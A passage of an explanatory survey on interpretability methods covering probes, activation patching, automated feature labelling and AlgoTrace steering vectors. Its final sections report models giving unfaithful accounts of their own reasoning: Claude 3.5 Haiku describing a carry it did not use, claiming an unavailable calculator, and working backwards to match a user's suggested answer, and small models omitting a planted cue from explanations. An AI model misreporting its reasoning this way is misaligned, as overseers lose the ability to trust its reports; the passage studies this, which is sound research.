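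To distinguish addition from the plus sign, researchers can include prompts where only one is present. Some can require addition without a plus sign, such as word problems or the journal citation in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 to 1959. A request to copy "36 + 59" or count its characters contains a plus sign but doesn't require addition, so a probe that labels the copying task "addition" is detecting the symbol. Researchers can also tell the model that "+" means "multiply" in a puzzle, as long as they check from its answers that it followed the instruction.

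In arithmetic, once the same symbol stands for different operations, a more formal control is to shuffle the operation labels among prompts that contain the same symbol and train new probes on them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 of the main probes beat their shuffled counterparts, so they must have read more than position.

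Even a probe that passes these tests might be detecting the operation the prompt calls for rather than the one the model performs. A model can represent that a problem is a multiplication and then recall or estimate the product.

### The base-digit experiment

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a network used the intermediate results that probes found in it. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. The network has to output that digit of N written in base B:

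answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean "round down", and "mod" gives the remainder. For N = 53, B = 4 and D = 2, the formula divides 53 by 4² = 16 and rounds down to 3. Then 3 mod 4 is 3, which matches the first digit of 311, the base-4 form of 53. For D = 1, the rounded quotient is 13, and 13 mod 4 is 1.

The formula suggests a procedure with one stage per operation. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were absent from training. Linear probes recovered every quantity in the formula from the networks' activations. The last column of the table shows how well a linear function predicts each quantity from N, B and D instead of from the activation.

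| Quantity | Where probes read it best | R² from activations | R² from N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N / B^D, rounded down | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities appear in roughly the order the staged procedure needs, and the last column shows that the probes' results don't come only from simple correlations with the inputs. A researcher could easily stop here and label the network "divides, rounds down, then takes the remainder".

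Probes could read much of the information about the intermediate quantities from untrained networks with the same design and random weights. Darade and Thorat found that training closed 98% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for B^D at layer 0, but never more than 32.8% for the quotients at the D token. Much of the apparent division therefore did not come from training.

They then blocked attention from the output positions to the D token, a few layers at a time. Layer numbers start at 0.

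| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

The output positions depend mostly on what they read at layer 1, which is the state of the D token after layer 0. The probes read the quotients best after layer 2, so the two results don't match well. But this doesn't settle what the output positions read, because B^D was perfectly readable after layer 0 and the quotients were already quite readable in the early layers.

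Patching gave a much clearer answer. Darade and Thorat replaced everything the output positions read from the D token with what they would have read there in another prompt, the donor. Each donor differed from the original prompt in only one of N, B and D, and had a different answer.

Suppose the original prompt has N = 53, B = 4 and D = 2, so the answer is 3. The donor prompt has N = 21 with the same B and D, so its quotient is 21 / 16 rounded down, which is 1. If the D token sends the quotient to the output positions, the patched network should answer 1. If it sends only the digit position, the answer should stay at 3, because both prompts ask for position 2.

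| Donor differs in | Kept the original answer | Gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The D token therefore sends information about which digit to report and nothing about N or B that affects the answer. This rules out the quotients and B^D, which would have changed with B. When Darade and Thorat patched only layer 1, using donors with a different D, 67.63% of answers switched to the donor's, so other layers also carry some of the information.

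A search for a smaller working circuit gave results consistent with this. The researchers kept about 20% of the attention connections they considered, counting each layer separately, and the networks still got 93.4% of the answers right. In these circuits, information about N, B and D travels mostly by separate routes and comes together at the output positions.

These results refute the label "divides N by B^D at the D token and passes the quotient on", but not the broader label "divides". Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, and some form of division could happen there. Their title uses "computed" to mean "causally used in forming the answer". Taking it to mean that the network never divides would go beyond the evidence.

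The unused quantities may be a by-product of the transformer applying the same weights at every token. Weights that help combine N, B and D at the output positions also act on the D token, where they can produce similar quantities that no later step uses.

### Reconstructing steps by search

Some methods reveal only the result of a step, so researchers have to guess the operation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, developed one for latent reasoning models, which don't write out their reasoning as text. Before it answers, such a model repeatedly feeds its final-layer activation back in as the next input. Each of these inputs is a latent token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, which they built on GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. Each model had six latent tokens.

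The researchers first checked whether the models needed the latent tokens. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any. Replacing each latent token with an average one changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so any apparent reasoning step read from those tokens would have had little effect on the answer. On arithmetic word problems, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 points, and the researchers looked for reasoning steps only in those problems.

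The logit lens often shows a number at a latent token but rarely shows an operator. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore take the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step and search for a calculation that produces it. The operands can be numbers from the prompt, results of earlier steps, or numbers that the lens ranks highly at an earlier token.

This search produces coincidental matches because many calculations have the same result. If the lens shows 4 and two 2s are available, both 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 fit. Six different numbers and four operators allow 90 two-number calculations, and the search also includes three-number calculations, so a small whole number will often match several.

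In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, Ali has 22 medals, his friend has 5 fewer, and the total number of medals awarded is 10 times what they have together. The lens shows 17 at one latent token. The search finds the sensible candidate 22 − 5, but it also finds 5 + 22 − 10, which makes no sense in this problem. To choose between candidates, the researchers change a number in the prompt, run the model again, and check whether the reading changes to match the candidate's new value.

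| Change to the prompt | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Lens shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The first change can't distinguish the two candidates, but the others can. The method tests each candidate three times, so 5 + 22 − 10 would also count as verified if only one success were required. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, the method found a fully verified chain of steps for 93% of correctly answered problems when it required one success, 84% when it required two, and 67% when it required all three. The strictest rule gives the most informative figure, but it will miss some real steps because a model can change its method or make a mistake after an edit.

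The same test would separate 2 + 2 from 2 × 2 if the researcher could change one of the 2s, since 3 + 2 is 5 and 3 × 2 is 6. But the researcher might not know which 2 in the prompt the step uses. Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoid this by excluding problems with repeated numbers. They also exclude problems with numbers that take more than one token. Together, these exclusions left 460 of the 1,319 test problems.

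Changing the prompt shows that the number in the activation depends on the inputs in the right way, but not that the model uses the number. The quotients in Darade and Thorat's networks would probably pass this test too, because probes could read them accurately for many values of N, B and D. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use the steps the researchers find, but they cite patching experiments by Cywiński and colleagues in which a CODI model needed its intermediate results.

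In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The right steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. The model answered 140, apparently by adding 40 to 100. But 60 was still among its ten highest-ranked tokens for the answer, so a search that was given the right steps found all of them in the activations. Across the four models, the search found all the right steps for 24% to 36% of wrongly answered problems when it could also take operands from the question. Chance explains only some of these cases, since the search found unrelated solutions in only 2% to 8% of problems, even with five attempts at each.

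### When a patch creates its own effect

Interventions can show whether a network uses a quantity, but they can also mislead. Blocking attention can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. This is one reason Darade and Thorat then used patching, which has a similar problem when the researcher copies only part of an activation.

Researchers often want to patch only one feature, which means patching a single direction v. To patch from prompt A into prompt B, they change B's activation along v to match A's and leave the rest alone:

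patched activation = x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

where v has length 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output in the expected way even when the network doesn't use v to carry the difference between the prompts.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on later parts of the network. The second strongly affects the output but is 0 for both prompts. Let x_A = (1, 0) and x_B = (−1, 0), and patch along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The formula adds (1, 1) to x_B, which gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value that neither prompt produced, so the output changes. Copying the whole activation from A would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

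Makelov and colleagues call the second direction dormant. They expect illusions like this to be common inside MLPs, where many directions don't affect later layers. If an MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, it loses at least three quarters of the directions in its neurons' activity when it writes to the stream.

Researchers found a real case in a task where a model chooses which of two names completes a sentence. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired output, found a direction in an MLP layer that earlier circuit work had considered unimportant. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives the effect of patching this direction as 46.7%, compared with −8% for patching the whole layer.

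The illusion may also explain why a small change to one layer's weights can alter a fact in a language model even when other evidence suggests that the model doesn't store the fact there. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so it can work by activating a dormant route.

The small example also suggests a check. If you remove the part of v that has no effect on later layers, only (0, 1) remains. Both prompts have the value 0 along it, so patching it does nothing. A direction that the network uses should still have an effect when patched after this removal. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the residual stream for the same task and confirmed its role with further experiments, so they don't reject the method altogether. They argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than patching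 inside an MLP.

Wu and colleagues disputed Makelov and colleagues' interpretation in a 2024 reply. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the same mathematics can be read another way, as Makelov and colleagues themselves discuss. In the example, activity along the other diagonal, u = (1, −1)/√2, also differs between the prompts and affects the output. Patching along v raises the second number by 1, and patching along u lowers it by 1. One could therefore say that the network represents the difference twice and that the two effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but find it implausible as a general account, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a circuit would contain such a pair. That seems a good reason to doubt the alternative reading, but it doesn't disprove it.

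Tanyel and Ayvaz approach the problem without having to decide which description is right. They prove that if you split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the example, 1 and −1 add up to 0. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way, and a larger effect doesn't mean the part isolates a concept more cleanly.

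The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions for the sentiment of film reviews, using the state just before the output. In one small model, patching the learned direction moved the output three times as far as patching the whole state. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they trained DAS to match the whole state's effect instead of exceeding it, most of the excess disappeared. The usual objective also found directions with strong effects at places inside the networks where patching the whole state had no significant effect. A researcher who looked only at the learned direction could easily label a place that contributes nothing measurable to the model's normal answer.

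Darade and Thorat's patching result doesn't have this weakness, because they copied everything the output positions read from the D token rather than training a direction. Their main finding is that changing N or B had no effect, but when a patch changes nothing, another route could have supplied the same information. Their circuit search makes that less likely, since it found no stable connection that brought N, B and D together before the output positions.

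## Labels written by an outside model

A large model contains far too many neurons and features for people to name one at a time. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons in its MLPs. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all of them. Their procedure has three steps for each neuron:

1. Find passages on which the neuron is most active, show them to GPT-4 with the neuron's activity at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the model in this role the explainer.
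2. Give GPT-4 the description and some passages without the activity, and have it predict the activity at each token.
3. Score the description by comparing the predictions with the neuron's real activity:

score = correlation(predicted activity, real activity)

A score of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than people's. Scores improved when the researchers had GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its labels, and when they used a more capable model to write the labels. GPT-4 is now an old model, so we can't judge from the 2023 scores how well current models write labels.

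A better explainer doesn't change what the score measures. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

### A stricter test

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases the label covers. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

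The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron, labelled "years, specifically four-digit years", was active on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another, and was also active in a sentence about revamping a website.

A label can score well and still do badly on this test because the score came from only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is

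1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The label would almost always get a perfect score, even though half of what it claims is false.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons affect the model's answers in the way their labels suggest. They collected neurons labelled with a common concept, such as numbers, and chose a task that depends on it, such as continuing "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" with the distance in kilometres. They replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on a prompt containing a different number and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by number labels had more effect than random ones, but much less than the neurons whose activity most closely followed the concept in the test prompts.

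That last comparison suggests that the labels failed partly because they were wrong about when neurons are active. If activity had nothing to do with effects, choosing neurons by their activity wouldn't have worked so well. Individual neurons may also be the wrong thing to label, since Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

Vague wording makes the problem worse for operations. Huang and colleagues point out that "numerical values" could describe either a first-layer neuron that detects a number or a middle-layer neuron that compares two numbers. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing labels.

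### Improvements since 2023

Researchers now label sparse autoencoder features more often than neurons, and they usually score a label on passages that the explainer hasn't seen. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a version in which a language model reads the label and predicts whether the feature is active in each new passage. The score is the share of correct predictions. *C²R* (2026) is a typical example, with 15 passages for writing the label and 15 for testing it. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched human ones 97.3% of the time, so the model applied the labels much as people would. But people would also miss any error that doesn't show up in the 15 test passages.

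Such errors can be systematic. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to follow a concept but is inactive in some arbitrary cases, where another feature is active instead. For example, a feature might be active on every even number except 48, which has its own feature. The label "even numbers" would pass nearly any test on random passages, and scoring one feature at a time wouldn't reveal the exception.

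*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats a label as a hypothesis and covers newer ways of testing it. Some systems have a language model design its own tests or revise a label after finding counterexamples. Researchers can also test a label on passages that nearly fit it, or repeat the procedure on a randomised model to see whether the labels look just as convincing. These methods are improvements, but most still test when a feature is active. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes feature interpretation as still mostly correlational.

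### Describing what a feature promotes

The obvious remedy is to label a feature by its effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of doing this. Their first method, VocabProj, applies the model's unembedding step directly to the feature's direction v:

token scores = W_U × LayerNorm(v)

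Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. An explainer then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. Only TokenChange is an intervention, because VocabProj never runs the model.

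Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ones written from the passages that activate a feature most. They used about 12,000 features and neurons from four models, and two tests:

- **Input test:** A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five activate it more on average.
- **Output test:** The researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, then do the same with two random features. The label passes if a language model can use it to pick the right text out of the three.

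Labels written from activating passages did better on the input test, and labels written from outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. Scores on the output test, where guessing would get 33%, reached about 66% for features in the residual stream but only 45% to 50% for features in MLPs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is fairly noisy.

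They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the output label was a broader version of the input label, in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation. One feature is active on text about business and competition but promotes the concept of war. Together, its two labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest by itself.

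### A feature for 6 and 9

Suppose an explainer received passages that activate the feature for 6 + 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of them would be sums like 36 + 59, so "numbers ending in 6 and 9" would be a natural label. The label would predict the feature's activity on those sums fairly well. But it would fail on the journal citation, because one of the two numbers Haiku adds there isn't in the text. It might also wrongly predict activity on a list of bus routes that includes 16 and 29.

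A longer label could correct these mistakes and still leave out what the feature does. The feature supplies the last digit of the answer, as Lindsey and colleagues showed by replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9.

An output label might not reveal this role either. The feature for 6 + 9 acts through a later feature for sums ending in 5. VocabProj skips the later layers, so it could miss this effect. TokenChange runs those layers and has a better chance of showing that 5, 15 and 25 become more likely. The label would then be "numbers ending in 5", which describes the effect correctly but leaves out addition.

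Together, the labels read "6 and 9 in, 5 out". This fits addition, but it also fits any other rule that gives a final digit of 5, such as 6 × 9 + 1 = 55. The feature for 9 + 9 distinguishes these two rules, because 9 + 9 = 18 ends in 8 and 9 × 9 + 1 = 82 ends in 2. "Addition" is therefore a claim about a set of features, and an explainer that labels one feature at a time lacks the evidence for it.

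### Function vectors and AlgoTrace

Some researchers start with an operation and look for a direction that produces it. Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2024. To make one, researchers give a model examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, and average the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for tasks of this kind. Adding the vector to the residual stream in a different prompt can make the model perform the task there.

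Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, adapted this method to steps in long written solutions, where nobody has said in advance what the steps are. They mainly studied Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with further training in reasoning. The procedure works like this:

1. Run Phi-4 on written solutions and save the layer-17 activation at every token.
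2. Sort the activations into 50 clusters with k-means, a method that puts each activation in the cluster with the nearest average.
3. Take 50 random tokens from each cluster, with the 15 tokens before and after each one, and have GPT-4o describe their "algorithmic role" in ten words or fewer.
4. Average the outputs of 35 attention heads, about 2% of the total, over all the tokens in a cluster. This gives a vector v for the cluster.
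5. Add v to the residual stream while Phi-4 writes a new solution, and count how often the named behaviour occurs.

The injection in the last step changes an activation h to

h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the vector, which should make the behaviour less common.

Most of the results concern the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. One cluster was active where the solutions used the nearest-neighbour heuristic, always going to the closest city not yet visited. Others were active around new routes, sums of distances, comparisons and final answers. Phi-4-Reasoning tended to start with the nearest-neighbour heuristic, whereas Phi-4 tended to try every route or guess at random. The clusters looked similar on problems with 9 and 13 cities. Lippl and colleagues also found related clusters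 in Qwen3-8B, an open model from another developer.

They also labelled clusters on three other kinds of problem:

- **3-SAT** asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of logical clauses. One cluster, more common in Phi-4-Reasoning, was active where a solution worked out what follows if a particular clause is true. Another, mostly in Phi-4, was active where a solution tried out values for single variables.
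- **AIME** is a mathematics competition. The clusters included solving equations and checking an answer by another approach. The checking cluster appeared almost exclusively in Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions.
- **Graph navigation** asks for the shortest path through a tree of connected rooms. One cluster, more common in Phi-4, was active where a solution planned and carried out a breadth-first search, which explores all the rooms one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on.

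### Naming a step from the text about it

In this procedure, GPT-4o receives only the tokens in a cluster and the surrounding text, not the activations, so it may name the step the text describes rather than the one the model being studied computes. Verbalizers read the activation itself, so they at least have access to the relevant evidence.

In the graph navigation task, the method a model describes could differ from the one it uses. The task closely resembles the one Brinkmann and colleagues used to train a small transformer, which found paths by working backward from the goal to the root. A language model could do the same but write that it was using breadth-first search, because solutions in its training text often mention that method. GPT-4o would label the cluster "breadth-first search" whether or not the model had used it. There is no evidence that Phi-4 misdescribes its method in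 this way, but the labels can't be used to rule it out.

The activations come from Phi-4 even when Phi-4-Reasoning wrote the solution. A cluster for the nearest-neighbour heuristic might therefore represent Phi-4 recognising the heuristic in another model's text rather than applying it. This distinction matters less for a language model than for a human reader, since the model predicts the next token in much the same way whether or not it wrote the earlier ones, but Phi-4 might have produced a different next step.

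GPT-4o's instructions also assume that the tokens have an algorithmic role. GPT-4o gave three clusters the same label, "edge weights in path calculations", although k-means had separated them. Lippl and colleagues had a language model sort the 46 clusters that appeared often enough to label. The model judged that eight of them reflected punctuation, identifiers or other patterns in the writing rather than distinct algorithmic steps.

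Lippl and colleagues report that GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with their own, but their table includes hand-written labels for only six of the 46 clusters, and for one of those six the two labels don't match well. That cluster is active on the total distance of a route. GPT-4o labelled it "proposed alternative routes" based on the highlighted tokens, while the researchers named it "compare or verify" because a comparison or check usually came next. The researchers' label better described what the cluster's vector does. Even if all six pairs had matched, both labels in a pair could easily have been wrong in the same way, because the researchers and GPT-4o were reading the same text.

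### What injection adds

Injection tests the names without relying on GPT-4o. The table shows how much each vector changed the behaviour it should affect, compared with no injection. The third column gives the best result across six layers and a range of strengths, and the last gives the result with the same setting for every vector.

| Vector | Behaviour measured | Best setting | Layer 17, strength 1.25 |
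|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of routes that follow the heuristic | +56.1% | +0.7% |
| Generate path | Number of different valid routes | +143.9% | +58.4% |
| Compute distance | Tokens before the first sum of distances | −86.5% | −85.9% |
| Final answer | Tokens before the final answer | −81.5% | −60.5% |
| Compare or verify | Number of comparison words | +1,103.7% | +30.5% |
| Compare or verify 2 | Number of verification words | +706.5% | −26.1% |

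At the best settings, a vector with a relevant name had the largest effect on each behaviour. Subtracting the "compute distance" vector also made distance calculations less likely. These results support the names, but choosing the best setting separately for each result makes the effects look larger and more reliable than they are. At the fixed setting, nearest neighbour failed, and so did the second verification vector, which reduced the number of verification words. Lippl and colleagues nevertheless describe nearest neighbour as the only exception, and say that it works better in slightly earlier layers.

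A vector might only make certain words more likely. To check this, the researchers added each vector just before the unembedding step, where no later layer can process it. The nearest-neighbour vector then increased the share of nearest-neighbour routes by about 23%, less than half its effect in earlier layers. They also built an imitation of each vector that promoted only the 100 tokens the original promoted most. Most imitations had weaker effects, which suggests that the originals do more than promote words. But the imitation of "compare or verify" increased comparison words by 2,458.5%, more than twice as much as the original did.

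"Compare or verify" is therefore the least convincing of these labels. At the setting that produced the most comparison words, the vector also reduced the number of different valid routes by 95.5%. The researchers had put sample routes in the solution before the injection, and the model might still have been comparing those, but counting words can't show whether it was. The evidence for "nearest neighbour" is better because the researchers checked the actual routes.

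Even a correct nearest-neighbour route doesn't establish how the model found it. For the six-city problem that Lippl and colleagues print, the heuristic starting from city 0 gives this route:

0 → 5 → 4 → 1 → 3 → 2 → 0

The nearest-neighbour route has length 37 + 26 + 28 + 27 + 32 + 45 = 195, which is also the shortest possible. A model that compared all 60 routes would choose the same one. So an injection that made Phi-4 better at finding short routes in general could also increase the share of nearest-neighbour routes.

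Lippl and colleagues tested their automatically discovered vectors only on the travelling salesperson problem, so the names of the 3-SAT and graph navigation clusters have no comparable support. They also injected four vectors from AIME solutions while Phi-4 solved travelling salesperson problems. All four significantly increased the number of routes and the share that followed the nearest-neighbour heuristic. The researchers take this as a sign that models reuse the same steps across tasks. But the vectors for equation solving and spatial reasoning both had these effects, so the vectors may share a more general effect, such as making Phi-4 write more like Phi-4-Reasoning.

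Their most specific result comes from vectors whose names didn't depend on GPT-4o. They made one vector from a simple task of giving the first node of a path and another from giving the last node. They injected each vector just after Phi-4 wrote a route in a travelling salesperson solution. The first vector made Phi-4 mention the first city more often, and the second did the same for the last city, but neither significantly changed how often it mentioned the other city. These names are more trustworthy than GPT-4o's because the researchers chose the tasks and knew the right answer to every example.

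They also added together two vectors made from simple tasks, one for finding the last node of a path and one for choosing the node with the higher reward. With the combined vector and no examples, Llama-3-8B did nearly as well on a task that needed both operations as it normally did with examples. The same method worked in only some of the other models they tried.

Injection gives much stronger evidence than GPT-4o's label, because it shows that a vector can produce a behaviour. But it doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way, or that the layer-17 activations in the cluster carry out the step. Lippl and colleagues took the vectors from the outputs of 35 attention heads across the model, which they chose using six simple word tasks such as antonyms and plurals. A more direct test of "nearest neighbour" would use problems where the heuristic doesn't give the shortest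 route and have Phi-4 name only the next city, without writing any reasoning. Researchers could then patch in the cluster's activations from a problem with different distances. If those activations carry the result of the heuristic, Phi-4 should name the city that was closest in the other problem.

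## Asking the model what it did

GPT-4o had to name Phi-4's steps from the surrounding text. When a model explains its own answer, its attention heads can also read the activations that led to that answer, but Claude 3.5 Haiku still described the wrong method for 36 + 59. It answered 95, in one word as instructed. When the researchers asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

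This arithmetic is correct, but the graph that Lindsey and colleagues traced for the answer 95 shows no carry. That fits their view that the model learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them.

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson similarly argued that people often explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, without having observed what caused it. In one of their experiments, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as the reason.

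The parallel with people is weaker for arithmetic. Someone who says they carried the one has usually followed the steps deliberately and can report them correctly, whereas Haiku accurately described a method it had not used. Researchers can also test a model's explanation more directly than a shopper's, by changing one activation and running the model again.

### Steps written before the answer

Haiku wrote about carrying after it had answered, so those words can't have helped it reach 95. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, later runs could have read the 1 and added it to the tens, making the words part of the calculation. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects how the model reaches the answer.

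A chain of thought can be faithful on one problem and not on another. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64, as its chain of thought described. When it needed cos(23423), which it can't compute directly, its chain of thought described using a calculator it didn't have. The graph suggested that it had guessed, perhaps using the statistical knowledge that the cosines of random numbers are often close to 1 or −1.

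In a third prompt, the user asked Haiku to multiply the same cosine by 5 and claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and giving 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its answer away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at those instead. A similar hint didn't change its result for the square root.

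The right label for that step is "divides 4 by 5", although the text presents it as finding a cosine. Checking the number might not have exposed this, because the cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, which rounds to 0.8, the result of the division. Lindsey and colleagues chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they might find, so the examples show that unfaithful steps occur but not how often.

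Written carries seem to help another model somewhat with addition. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved after successive stages of training. Writing out the steps significantly improved only the final version's accuracy, by 6.2 percentage points, and that gain wasn't significantly larger than the first version's. Dalton also gave each version reasoning written by the others. All three did best with the final version's reasoning, but they might have calculated from it, checked their work against it or copied an answer.

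Dalton then blocked attention to selected lines while the final version wrote the rest of its solution. Blocking the line that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random line. The line before it often contained the carry too, so the model could probably recover it from there. Blocking both lines changed the digit in that column significantly more often than blocking a random pair did. This is only moderate evidence that the model uses the carries it writes down, because blocking both lines also affected other digits and the model's ability to finish.

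The evidence for a carry inside the network was weaker. Probes could read carries from the activations, but Dalton couldn't reliably change them. In 64 pairs of sums, patching activations never produced the complete answer that a changed carry should give. A trained intervention produced it in 12.5% of cases for the final version. A carry can therefore be a reasonable label for a step in a model's written work even when researchers can't find a working carry in its activations. Dalton didn't ask the models to explain their answers afterwards, so these results are little evidence about reports like Haiku's.

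### A cause that explanations leave out

To test an explanation given afterwards, a researcher needs to know what caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, planted a cause. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question with an extra sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, X, which was always wrong. Four small models answered 2,116 questions with and without this cue. Its effect is

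effect = share answering X with the cue − share answering X without it

The subtraction matters because the three main models chose X about 22% of the time without the cue. Eftekharizadeh then had each model complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because" and counted the explanations that attributed the answer to the expert.

| Model | Effect of the cue | Explanations that cite the cue |
|---|---|---|
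| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.8% or less |

Counting errors don't seem to explain the low rates. Eftekharizadeh checked every explanation flagged by an automatic detector and searched the others for mentions it had missed. The search found eight more among 8,464 explanations. In seven of those, the explanation hit the 48-token limit just before naming the expert, so a longer limit might have raised the rates slightly.

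Qwen3-8B cited the cue in 16.7% of its explanations when it had resisted the cue, compared with 3.12% when it had followed it. But the prompt always presented X, the answer the cue suggested, as the model's own, so when the model had resisted the cue, it was justifying an answer it hadn't chosen.

The planted cue comes from earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, who showed that a chain of thought can also leave out a feature that changed the answer. Eftekharizadeh cites a later study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged using a hint in only a minority of cases. So the omission also occurs when models write out their reasoning before answering.

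### Does the explanation use the cue?

When an explanation never mentions the expert, the model may have built it from the answer alone, or the explanation may depend on the cue without naming it. Both possibilities produce the same text, so Eftekharizadeh used three kinds of test to look for the cue's influence in the main models' activations.

One test looked for a small set of components that carried the cue's effect on the explanation. The chosen components had 1.85 times the effect of random components of the same kind from the same layers, below the required factor of 2. Their effect was also small compared with its variation between questions.

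Another test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's predictions for the explanation by 0.194. Activations from a run with a different cue shifted them by 0.189, so almost any activations would probably have had a similar effect. With better-matched prompts, the difference in effect between the two cues was indistinguishable from zero.

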